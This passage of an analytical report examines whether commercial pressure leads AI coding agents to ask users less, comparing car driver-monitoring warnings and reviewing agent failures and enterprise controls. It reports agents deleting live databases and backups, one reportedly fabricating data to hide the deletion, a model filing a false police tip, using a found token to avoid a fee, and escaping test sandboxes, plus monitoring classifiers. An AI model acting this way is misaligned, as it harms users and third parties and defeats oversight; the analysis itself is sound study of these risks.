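Better tools could remove many of the stops to ask for diagnostic information, with no loss to users. Most other stops depend on something only the user can provide. If Claude Code stopped offering choices while users' instructions stayed just as vague, greater competence would be a less convincing explanation for the change. Anthropic could check for this by publishing the same table for each new model.

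Training Claude to hand decisions back to users may also have lost Anthropic some business. Cursor's Lin preferred GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.5 for long projects, partly because Opus 4.5 returned control quickly.

### Instructions to ask less

A vendor can also reduce questions by changing the instructions its product adds to every conversation, without retraining the model. Milco's *Proceed Without Asking* quotes one such passage from Claude Code. It tells the model that the user isn't watching and can't answer during the task, so a question will block the work. It continues: "For reversible actions that follow from the original request, proceed without asking." The passage still tells the model to stop for destructive actions.

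This rule is mostly sensible for unattended runs because a mistake the user can undo usually does little harm, though it can still waste a night's work.

The instruction was also wrong about Milco, who was using manual mode, where the user approves actions, and so was presumably there to answer questions. The passage appears only in some configurations, and Milco speculates that Anthropic may be testing it on some users or withholding it from business accounts. One user's report isn't enough to tell how common it is.

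Anthropic's prompting guide for Fable 5.2 also helps developers discourage unnecessary stops, but the company has worked to make questions easier to answer. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* explains that it built Claude Code's question tool because answering in plain text seemed to take users longer than it should. The company would have had little reason to build the tool if it wanted only to eliminate questions.

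As a temporary fix for the instruction, Milco added a section called "Collaborative Operation" to the file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads. This is weak evidence against premise 3, that products sell better when they ask less, because a customer tried to turn the questions back on. But Milco had to find the hidden instruction first, and most users would see only an agent that didn't ask.

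## Attention warnings and hands-free marketing in driver assistance

Carmakers had to decide how often to interrupt their customers years before anyone sold a coding agent. **Partial automation** steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver watches the road and takes over when the system fails. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise all work this way, although some of the names suggest otherwise. Because the driver usually has nothing to correct, their attention tends to drift. The car therefore checks for signs of attention and, if it detects none, gives a warning that drivers call a nag.

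If market pressure removes interruptions that protect people, it has had longer to do so in driver assistance than in software agents. Some warnings have become less demanding, but carmakers have also found better ways to check on drivers, and regulators have forced some changes.

### How a car checks on its driver

The older method uses a sensor that measures turning force on the steering wheel. If it detects none for a while, the system assumes the driver's hands are off the wheel. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes the warnings in a 2020 Tesla Model 3. A small picture of gray hands appears on the screen with an instruction to turn the wheel slightly, and a blue light flashes. If the driver doesn't respond, the hands turn red and the car sounds one tone, then two. Finally, a continuous alarm sounds, the car slows down, and the driver can't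 use Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

Carmakers often start with mild warnings to avoid annoying or startling people. According to Mueller and colleagues, many regular users find the reminders only mildly annoying but dislike lockouts much more.

The steering sensor can be wrong in both directions. A driver who is watching the road with still hands on the wheel may get a warning, while a weight attached to the wheel can satisfy the sensor when nobody is watching. In 2018, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, told the seller of one such device, Autopilot Buddy, to stop selling it. Drivers could also go a long time without touching the wheel. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) recalls an earlier crash in Williston, Florida, before which Autopilot had been on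 for 37 minutes. The sensor had detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes but can't order changes.)

The newer method uses a camera pointed at the driver's face to estimate where the driver is looking. This is closer to measuring attention than checking for hands on the wheel, though it can't detect whether the driver is thinking about the road. Carmakers can also sell hands-free driving, because drivers no longer have to hold the wheel to show that they are paying attention.

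### Drivers learn the timing

Mueller and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings in just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, or about one every three miles. They had at least one hand on the wheel for about half of the warnings, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

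From the first week to the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road and how quickly they had to nudge the wheel to keep reminders from escalating. Around the time of the warnings, they looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did unrelated things more often. A carmaker that tracked only escalated warnings would have wrongly concluded that drivers were becoming more careful.

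This resembles approval fatigue among software users. The drivers got faster at responding to the warnings, but a response was no longer a good sign that they were paying attention. Similarly, a programmer who clicks "allow" within a second has met the product's requirement without necessarily checking anything.

The study had no comparison group of drivers without warnings, so it can't show whether the drivers would have been safer without them. Several short lapses may also be less dangerous than one long one. Only 72 of the warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. One driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts. Lockouts, the harshest measure, therefore affected few people, though perhaps the ones who most needed them.

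A second IIHS study gave 29 volunteers a Volvo with Pilot Assist for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the system on than when driving unassisted. Volvo improved the attention reminders partway through the study, but drivers with the latest version were still distracted more than 30% of the time while using Pilot Assist. The researchers had also begun recruiting people who drove more on highways, so they couldn't isolate the effect of the new reminders.

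IIHS has found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, which makes these lapses harder to accept. Nissan Rogues with partial automation had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than vehicles without crash avoidance systems, but the difference was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little use for the automation. Other features of those cars, such as their headlights, or differences between their drivers probably explain the lower crash rate.

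### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA spent two years examining roughly 1,000 crashes with Autopilot on. ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* reports that the agency found the system gave drivers a false sense of security. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, after meetings with NHTSA, and accepted in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

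The fix was a software update that, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), made the warnings larger on some models and monitored drivers more strictly just after they turned Autopilot on and when they approached traffic lights or similar controls off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings would lose Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added an option to turn Autopilot on with one pull of the lever, which was meant to make it clearer when the car had stopped steering.

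In spring 2024, NHTSA closed the original investigation and opened another into whether the fix worked. Its reasons included the following:

- **Crashes had continued.** NHTSA counted 20 in cars that already had the update. Nine cars had struck something in their path.
- **Some warnings seemed unchanged.** When testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.
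- **Drivers could undo part of the fix.** The single-pull option was off by default in recalled cars, and drivers could change the setting while moving.
- **Tesla had already adjusted it.** The company had changed the sensitivity of the stricter monitoring that followed activation.

The 20 crashes don't establish that the update failed, because it could have prevented many others. To find out, NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven with and without the update. The agency doesn't seem to have announced a conclusion. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) lists 2,002,587 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.6%, as having received the update by July 2025.

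### Fewer nags in Full Self-Driving

Tesla made Full Self-Driving less demanding of drivers. In 2024, the system began relying mainly on the cabin camera to check attention, so drivers who kept looking at the road no longer had to keep nudging the wheel. This could be an improvement, since nudging the wheel was poor evidence of attention. In December 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the latest version would allow texting, depending on the surrounding traffic. That is harder to defend, because nearly every American state bans texting at the wheel.

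Tesla's official position is stricter. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that the company has said both systems require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel. In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the US government to act on 43 videos, 17 of them from that year, that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas. He also asked whether NHTSA had tested the safeguards with the camera blocked, or with drivers wearing sunglasses or hats to interfere with the camera.

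The videos can't show how common this is. But if they are genuine, the warnings failed to keep those drivers awake, and tired drivers are the ones who need them. NHTSA also has two investigations into Full Self-Driving, covering 3.2 million and 2.9 million cars. They mostly concern how the system handles poor visibility and traffic laws.

### What California changed

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) filed accusations against Tesla in November 2023 over the names of its products. From May 2021, the company had advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and described trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced the decision in December 2025 that the names were misleading. Tesla had 60 days to deal with the term "Autopilot" or lose its license to sell cars in the state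 for 30 days.

In February 2026, California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in the state. The company had already renamed its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Carscoops (2026) reports that Tesla also discontinued Autopilot in the United States and Canada, but that it had sued to overturn the finding against it four days before the DMV cleared the company.

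Whatever comes of the lawsuit, the threat of losing sales changed Tesla's marketing within two months of the decision. The decision didn't require Tesla to change how the car monitors drivers. Names may still matter for safety, because drivers' beliefs about what their car can do vary widely by brand. In a survey cited by NTSB of owners from three carmakers, the share comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%. Owners who were more comfortable also reported doing more unrelated things at the wheel.

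### Two crashes in hands-free Fords

Ford sells BlueCruise by subscription. On certain mapped highways, drivers can take their hands off the wheel while a camera on the steering column tracks their gaze. If they look away for five seconds, the car warns them, then adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes.

In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda at almost 75 mph in San Antonio. The NTSB found that the Ford's driver had received warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, the driver looked mainly at the navigation screen and glanced at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The glances were too short for the driver to notice the Honda, but each one restarted the system's five-second timer, so the system recorded the driver as attentive.

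A week later, another Mach-E hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia at 72 mph, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. That driver had been drinking and was probably using a phone. When investigators tested the same model with someone looking at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel, the camera recorded the person as looking at the road.

Neither car braked. Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph, because the system might mistake a sign or a bridge for a vehicle and brake suddenly in traffic. Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars, but Ford didn't expect it to recognize a stationary vehicle in those conditions. Ford's choice was reasonable if drivers were watching the road, so it depended on the same monitoring that failed. Anthropic faced a similar tradeoff when it added a second stage to its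 automated reviewer, because the new stage cut false alarms but let more harmful actions through.

The two crashes killed three people, all of them in other cars, while the drivers of the Fords had minor injuries. The people who had chosen the convenience of hands-free driving were harmed far less than those who hadn't, though two crashes are too few to show whether this is typical.

The NTSB compares Ford's system with the stricter requirements for a top rating from Euro NCAP, a program that rates the safety of new cars in Europe.

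| What the system checks | Mach-E in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected at 10 seconds in total within any 30 |
| Look at the road that restarts the clock | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated short looks |
| Phone at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

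Ford's warning was weak because it counted glances that were too short to be useful. None of the San Antonio driver's last three glances would have restarted Euro NCAP's clock, so Ford could have improved its warning without alerting attentive drivers more often.

The NTSB asked Ford to fix these faults in new cars and asked NHTSA to require better monitoring from every carmaker. Shepardson reports that Ford promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration", and that NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise pending in spring 2026.

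### Ratings and rules

In March 2024, IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) introduced ratings to encourage carmakers to build better safeguards. Of the first 14 systems, one was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. The results for five well-known systems come from IIHS:

| System | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures | Safety features | Overall |
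|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Marginal | Good | Acceptable | Good | Acceptable |
| GM Super Cruise | Poor | Good | Good | Good | Marginal |
| Ford BlueCruise | Acceptable | Good | Marginal | Poor | Poor |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Acceptable | Poor | Poor |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Acceptable | Acceptable | Poor | Poor |

Tesla's results are for software that predates the recall. The "safety features" column covers whether a driver can use the automation with emergency braking or lane-departure protection turned off. Ford let drivers turn off emergency braking, which probably explains its low score in that column.

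Super Cruise and BlueCruise, which are sold as hands-free, had the highest rating for reminders, while Autopilot had the lowest. Evidently, a system can be marketed as hands-free and still have good warnings. BlueCruise and Ford's other system also shared the best monitoring rating in the group. But BlueCruise's camera could still mistake a driver looking at a phone for one watching the road, which suggests that the standard was low.

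The ratings don't seem to have put much pressure on carmakers so far. In January 2026, the IIHS list still contained only the 2024 results. In September, the redesigned Tesla Model Y won the institute's highest award (IIHS, *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards*, 2026). The award depends on crash tests, headlights and crash prevention, but not on these safeguards. Kelley Blue Book reports that the institute plans to add driver monitoring to the criteria. Until it does, a carmaker with a poor safeguard rating can still advertise the award.

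Europe has stricter requirements for driver monitoring than the United States, which has no federal standard for it. In addition to Euro NCAP's requirements, EU law has since 2024 required new models to have systems that warn distracted drivers, and since July 2026 the rule has covered all new cars. These systems must work whether or not the automation is on, and carmakers can't gain an advantage by leaving them out. UN Regulation 171 sets rules for approving partial automation in the countries that apply it. Its original 2024 version required warnings when drivers took their hands off the wheel or stopped watching the road.

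### What moved the carmakers

Customers seem to have pushed carmakers toward hands-free driving. Ford charges for it, and Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026) links to the company's plan for a 2028 system that also lets drivers take their eyes off the road. But customers who pay for hands-free driving don't necessarily want lenient warnings. Testing premise 3, that products which ask less sell better, would require comparing sales of similar cars that differ mainly in how often they warn drivers.

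Carmakers also replaced some warnings based on steering sensors with camera monitoring, which interrupts attentive drivers less and can catch people who hold the wheel without looking at the road. Vendors of coding agents made a similar change when they replaced permission prompts with automated reviewers. But an automated reviewer takes over the user's job of checking the agent's actions, while the camera only checks that the driver is still supervising the car.

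Another way to keep drivers attentive is to leave them some of the work. The NTSB cites research on systems that share the steering with the driver. These systems follow the lane less precisely, and drivers stay more engaged because they can feel that the car isn't perfect. A carmaker that chose this design would have to sell a car that seems to drive slightly worse, and buyers on a short test drive might well prefer the more dangerous design.

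The clearest changes came from authorities with the power to force an update or stop sales. The recall updated the software in two million cars, and California's decision led to a change in a product's name. Both are evidence against premise 5, that nothing corrects the market when products require too little of their users. But the recall came after years of crashes, and within months NHTSA questioned whether it had worked. Regulators can verify new software in a car much more easily than they can verify that drivers have started watching the road.

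### Where the comparison with software agents fails

Investigators look into deaths on the road. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into crashes involving Teslas and driver assistance. Carmakers must also report certain crashes that involve partial automation. By contrast, an AI agent that exposes a shop's customer records may leave no visible damage, and the customers may never learn which product exposed them.

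Even the count of crashes is incomplete. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while nine carmakers reported fewer than 10 each. The NTSB suspects much of the gap exists because Tesla's cars automatically send it crash reports. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. A carmaker that collects less data can therefore look safer in the official figures, and a vendor of software agents could likewise look safer by keeping fewer logs.

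It can also be hard for outsiders to determine what caused a crash, and knowing only that a system was in use isn't enough to blame it. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median and killed a man*, describes a report to regulators in which the details were redacted. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, covers a death that followed the driver's intervention.

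A regulator can also demand a recall from any carmaker. Within eight months of Tesla's recall, 94% of the affected cars had the update. Vendors of coding agents could change a default at least as quickly, but no American agency has a comparable role in making them do so.

The largest difference is how much time the user has. At the speed of the San Antonio crash, a car travels about 550 feet during Ford's five-second timer. The driver has to be watching before anything goes wrong, because the car can't safely stop in the middle of a highway to wait for an answer. An agent that is about to delete customer records can usually stop and wait, even if its user is asleep, and the worst result of waiting may be a lost night's work.

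A car's attention warning is also simpler to respond to than an agent's question. "Look at the road" has one correct response, and the system needs no information from the driver. This makes the warning more like a permission prompt than a question about which branches to delete. A programmer who answers a good clarifying question gets the result they wanted, a benefit drivers don't get from learning to silence a warning. Agents might therefore keep asking such questions even if the market had removed every warning from cars.

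## Whether costly failures make vendors more cautious

No American agency can recall a coding agent, so after a failure only customers, publicity or the vendor's own judgment can push the vendor to be more cautious. Premise 5 is that nothing corrects the market when agents ask too little. It would be wrong if serious losses led vendors to restore the missing questions or add an equally good check.

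### Four possible responses to a failure

After a public failure, a vendor can do one or more of the following:

- **Ask more.** The product or the agent stops for the user where it used to carry on.
- **Add a check that needs no user.** The vendor takes away some of the agent's access, for example, or adds an automated reviewer.
- **Make the damage easier to undo.** The agent can still make the mistake, but the user can reverse it.
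- **Change only the wording.** The vendor apologizes, adds a warning to the manual or tells users to be more careful.

Asking more is the only response that restores the missing question, but a new check or an undo button can be just as good if it would have prevented or repaired the same loss. For example, the shop's database command had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $2,000 of damage, an expected loss of $2.00. If better backups cut the repair cost to $50, the expected loss falls to $0.05, and a $0.50 prompt isn't worth answering even for a perfect reader. Backups don't help if the harm is a leak of customers' addresses.

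A safeguard added after a failure protects more users if it is on by default, because many users never turn on optional ones. If customers leave a vendor after a failure, other vendors have a reason to prevent similar failures.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent. He had declared a code freeze, instructing the agent to stop making changes, but it deleted the app's live database anyway. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin said the agent then fabricated reports and user data to cover this up. The agent also told him that restoring the data wouldn't work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually.

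The code freeze was only an instruction to the model. At the time, Replit's apps used a single database for both development and live customer data, so the product didn't stop the agent from changing the live data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund. Tom's Hardware reported that within days Replit had started giving apps separate databases for development and live use. The company was probably already working on this, since it would be hard to build in a weekend, though Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes it as a response to the backlash.

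Replit's documentation now states that the agent can't modify the live database. This is stronger protection than a permission prompt, which only works if the user reads it. But when a user publishes an app, Replit applies any changes the agent made to the structure of the development database to the live one as well. If the agent removed the column that records each order's currency, and the programmer published without noticing, the shop could still lose that data.

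Replit also introduced Plan Mode, in which the agent discusses the work without changing the code. This is the closest Replit came to making the agent consult users more, but users have to select the mode. The default is still the mode that builds, according to Replit's announcement as reproduced by PulseAugur.

Lemkin had written that he would "never trust" Replit again, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Within days he was still using it, after what he called "mega improvements". He later described on SaaStr's site how he had built more than ten apps this way and given a talk at Replit about them. Lemkin stayed despite having the most public reason to leave, but a well-known investor who writes about software is not a typical customer, and others may have left quietly.

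### PocketOS and a forgotten access token

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. In April 2026, its founder, Crane, was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 when the agent deleted the company's live database and its backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. The rental companies lost service because of an agent they hadn't chosen, and Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some of them can't operate without the software.

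Railway, which hosted the database, published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In it, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found an access token (a saved key that lets a program act on the user's behalf) on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the account, and the agent used it to send a delete command straight to Railway's servers. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database, and Abdelwahab writes that it treated the deletion as a reasonable step toward fixing an unrelated problem. He doesn't mention which approval setting Cursor was using.

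A person who deleted the same storage through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but the direct command took effect immediately. Railway recovered all the data and, within the week, extended the 48-hour delay to direct commands. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to show more clearly how much access each token gives.

Railway didn't add a confirmation step to the direct route. Such a step would probably have been useless unless a person had to answer it, because an agent that has decided to delete something can also confirm the deletion.

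Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a similar announcement. Anthropic had already described this kind of failure in its March post on auto mode, in which an agent hit a login error and searched the computer's files for other tokens instead of asking for permission. The company had also documented the same overeager behavior in tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was using. Auto mode blocks such searches, but it is part of Claude Code, and PocketOS was using the model through another company's product.

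Auto mode was partly a response to failures. Anthropic's internal incident log includes cases in which one agent uploaded an engineer's login token to a shared computing cluster and another tried to change the structure of a live database.

Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's own agent, which he says holds destructive operations for the user to review. But *Incident Report*, a post by murphycrews on Railway's forum, describes that agent replacing a user's working credentials and deploying the result without confirmation. This is one unverified complaint, though a system built to catch deletions could plausibly miss an overwritten setting.

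### Caution inside the lab

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described actions Claude models had taken on real websites. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives details of the best-known case. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, it came to a page about an unsolved murder and used the police tip form to report having seen someone "matching the description", though the page contained no description. The website marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days after it was sent.

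The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't mention forms. Agents in AM-Bench rarely asked about gaps like this, and in an automated test there was nobody to ask. In other cases, the model worked around a clear restriction. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee.

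Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Vendors advertise a similar quality when they sell agents for long runs. A useful agent has to keep going after a timeout but stop when it encounters a fee, and it doesn't learn the difference from training that rewards only finished work.

Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports that the company still cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior.

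Anthropic had already tightened its tests after four earlier incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed another set of transcripts with internet access, where the fourth was found. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

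Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The response is milder for customers, whose agents in auto mode normally keep working after a refused command and look for another way. The difference may be justified, because an escape attempt is more alarming than most refused commands. But ending the task would also annoy customers far more than it annoys a lab running its own tests.

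A lab's internal caution is weak evidence of how cautious its products will be. Cutting off the internet makes Anthropic's tests less realistic and slows its researchers, but it gives customers no reason to switch to a rival. Thirteen days after the October report, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps. In November it advertised Claude Fable 5.2 as able to run for days. Anthropic may reasonably believe that its reviewer makes this safe, but the incidents didn't lead it to sell an agent that stops more often.

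Some of the caution may still reach customers. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic was changing its training to make such behavior less likely. That training could teach a model to respect a fee without teaching it to ask the user whether to pay it. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had also slowed some releases, which presumably reduces their sales. Slower releases affect who gets a new model and when, rather than how often the model asks for help.

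### Why 290 reports don't give a failure rate

The Replit and PocketOS deletions became news, so they may not be typical. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers more ordinary failures. It draws on 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, and 205 of them are complaints or bug reports on GitHub. The rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a government database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

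Problems with user review were a cause in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approving each one, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to help (at least six involved both). A report could list several causes. The model's behavior contributed to 168 and weaknesses in the surrounding program to 218, so the user wasn't solely to blame in the 105.

Permission prompts would have prevented only about 11 of the 80 losses if those users had caught dangerous commands as rarely as Anthropic's paid testers did. That estimate is rough, since people may read prompts more carefully when their own files are at risk.

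The study can't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many sessions went well or how many failures went unreported. Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm, while the others describe a demonstrated attack or a weakness that hadn't yet hurt anyone. There were about 1,600 harmful events if people publicly report one in ten, but about 1.6 million if they report one in 10,000. For the same reason, the 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex don't show that Claude Code is more dangerous. It may have had more users, or users who were more likely to report problems on GitHub.

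Comparing settings is just as difficult. Auto-approval contributed to 28% of the reports, and 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. The similarity of these figures doesn't show that bypass mode is hardly riskier than answering prompts, because the reports cover 13 products, some bypass sessions run on disposable machines, and some reports probably don't mention the setting.

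The collection is also skewed toward visible damage. Where it was possible to tell, 83% of users had noticed the harm immediately. In 8% of cases, the affected user never noticed. These cases typically involved silent theft of passwords or keys, and security researchers reported them. A vendor that learns from complaints will therefore hear far more about deleted files than about stolen credentials.

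### Better substitutes, or too little pressure

| Failure | Asks more by default | New check that needs no user | Easier to undo | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | No, planning is optional | Agent can't modify the live database | Better rollback | Customers |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | No | None announced | 48-hour delay, added by Railway | Railway's customers |
| Agents overstepping inside Anthropic, before March 2026 | No, users see fewer prompts | Auto mode | No | Customers |
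| Claude's cybersecurity tests, reported July to September 2026 | No, but an alert goes to staff | Classifier that ends the task | No | Anthropic and outsiders |
| Claude on real websites, reported October 2026 | No | Internet cut off during tests | No | Anthropic and outsiders |

None of the vendors in these cases responded by making its product ask customers more questions by default. One explanation is that vendors learn from failures to build safeguards that work better than questions. Replit's response fits this explanation well. A prompt would have asked Lemkin to approve a command he might not have read, whereas now the agent cannot run it.

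YoloFS, an experimental system from the researchers behind the 290 reports, takes this approach further by holding an agent's file changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. It interrupts the user only for access that its rules don't already cover, such as reading a private login key, because reading a secret can't be undone. On 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, the system interrupted the user less often than the ordinary arrangement did and had the same success rate of 99%.

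The less flattering explanation is that failures are too rare, and too easy to blame on users, to change what vendors do. The Stack describes a furious debate over who was at fault in the Replit case and doubts that Lemkin's quickly built project should be called "production". Some programmers who discussed the PocketOS deletion online blamed its founder for not understanding the hosting service. Vendors can also blame settings that users changed. One Cursor user in the 290 reports had turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

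The same failure has happened again, which also counts against the idea that vendors learn. Nine months after Replit separated its databases, Cursor's agent deleted a live database. But Replit could fix the problem by itself because it runs both the agent and the database, while Cursor can't add a 48-hour delay to another company's hosting service. Cursor could have its agent refuse to delete databases or ask the user first, and asking is the option customers would notice most.

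How a vendor responds to failures probably depends on how many customers they drive away. Suppose a vendor has 100,000 subscribers who each pay $240 a year, and expects one bad failure a year unless it acts. A new confirmation prompt would prevent the failure but drive away 5% of subscribers, which would cost $1.2 million. An undo system would work equally well and cost $200,000, without driving anyone away. A failure that drives away 2% of subscribers would cost $480,000, so the vendor would build the undo system. A failure that drives away only 0.5% would cost $120,000, so the vendor would be better off apologizing. The prompt makes commercial sense only if the failure would drive away more than 5% of subscribers and no cheaper fix exists.

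Both explanations can be right, for different losses. Vendors have quickly made fairly good fixes after visible damage to a paying customer's own data. There is much less evidence that they learn from harm that is hidden or falls on someone else. The fixes also have gaps. A 48-hour delay won't save storage that an agent deletes at 6 p.m. on Friday if nobody notices until Monday morning, and it won't recover a customer list that the agent has already sent to another company.

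One would therefore most expect vendors to resume asking users before actions that could leak data. In November, Anthropic added a prompt before Claude Code sent the user's email address over the network, but removed it after six days.

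## Company administrators, liability and insurance

Even when a vendor has little reason of its own to make its agents check with users, others may give it one. A company can lock the settings on its employees' agents, a court can make a careless company pay for damage, and an insurer can charge more for risky agents. Any of these could correct a market in which agents check with users too rarely, which would be evidence against premise 5. But they could also leave the agents unchanged and affect only who bears the loss.

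### What administrators can lock

An employee who approves commands without reading them risks the employer's data. The employer has more to lose than the employee, so it has a stronger reason to want a check that works. Its administrators control coding agents through **managed settings**, which override employees' own choices.

Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* includes a sample policy for Claude Code. It turns off bypass mode, stops the agent from reading files that usually hold passwords, and ignores every permission rule developers have written for themselves. Ignoring those rules would disable the broad Python rules that make many users' permission prompts nearly useless.

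Administrators can also add prompts. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes "ask" rules, which make Claude Code wait for a person's approval before running any matching command, such as one that uploads code to a shared server. The automated reviewer can't give that approval instead. A "deny" rule blocks a command outright, even in bypass mode. Companies can also write instructions for the reviewer in plain English, but a developer can override some of these by adding a personal exception.

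OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes similar controls for Codex. An administrator can forbid Full Access and the setting under which the agent never requests approval. Administrators can write rules that require a prompt before particular commands or ban them, but these rules can't loosen restrictions. An administrator can also require automated review, which stops employees from choosing to approve requests by hand. Managed settings can therefore make an agent stop for its user more often or less often.

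In June, GitHub added a narrower control that lets administrators prevent Copilot from automatically skipping permission prompts in VS Code and in Copilot's command-line version (*Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*, 2026). GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a control for each tool an agent can use. By default, read-only tools run without a prompt, while tools that write or delete need the user's approval.

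| Product | Administrators can forbid | Administrators can require |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Bypass mode, auto mode, chosen commands, developers' own permission rules | A prompt before chosen commands |
| Codex | Full Access, running without approvals, chosen commands | A prompt before chosen commands, or automated review |
| GitHub Copilot | Skipping permission prompts | Nothing further under the June setting |
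| GitLab | Chosen tools | A prompt before chosen tools |

Some of these locks can fail without anyone noticing. Codex downloads a company's rules from OpenAI and keeps a copy. If the download fails and it has no valid copy, it runs without the rules. Claude Code can receive rules from several places, but by default it uses only the highest-ranked source and ignores the rest without a warning. If the online shop bans bypass mode in a file on each laptop, and someone later uses Anthropic's web console to choose which model employees get, the ban may stop applying because the console outranks the file. Administrators who know about this problem can avoid it by setting Claude Code to combine its sources.

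All these controls concern permission prompts. An administrator can guarantee that Claude Code stops before uploading code, but not that it asks which branches the user meant by "old branches". The closest substitute is a written instruction to ask when a request is unclear, and the model may not follow it.

### How three companies use auto mode

Anthropic treated companies more cautiously than individuals when it introduced auto mode. In March, it let administrators block auto mode and left the feature off by default in the desktop app. In August, it gave Enterprise administrators extra time before changing their default. This was sensible, since a company may have approved Claude Code on the understanding that employees would confirm its actions. But the delay was short, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how many administrators kept manual approval after the default changed.

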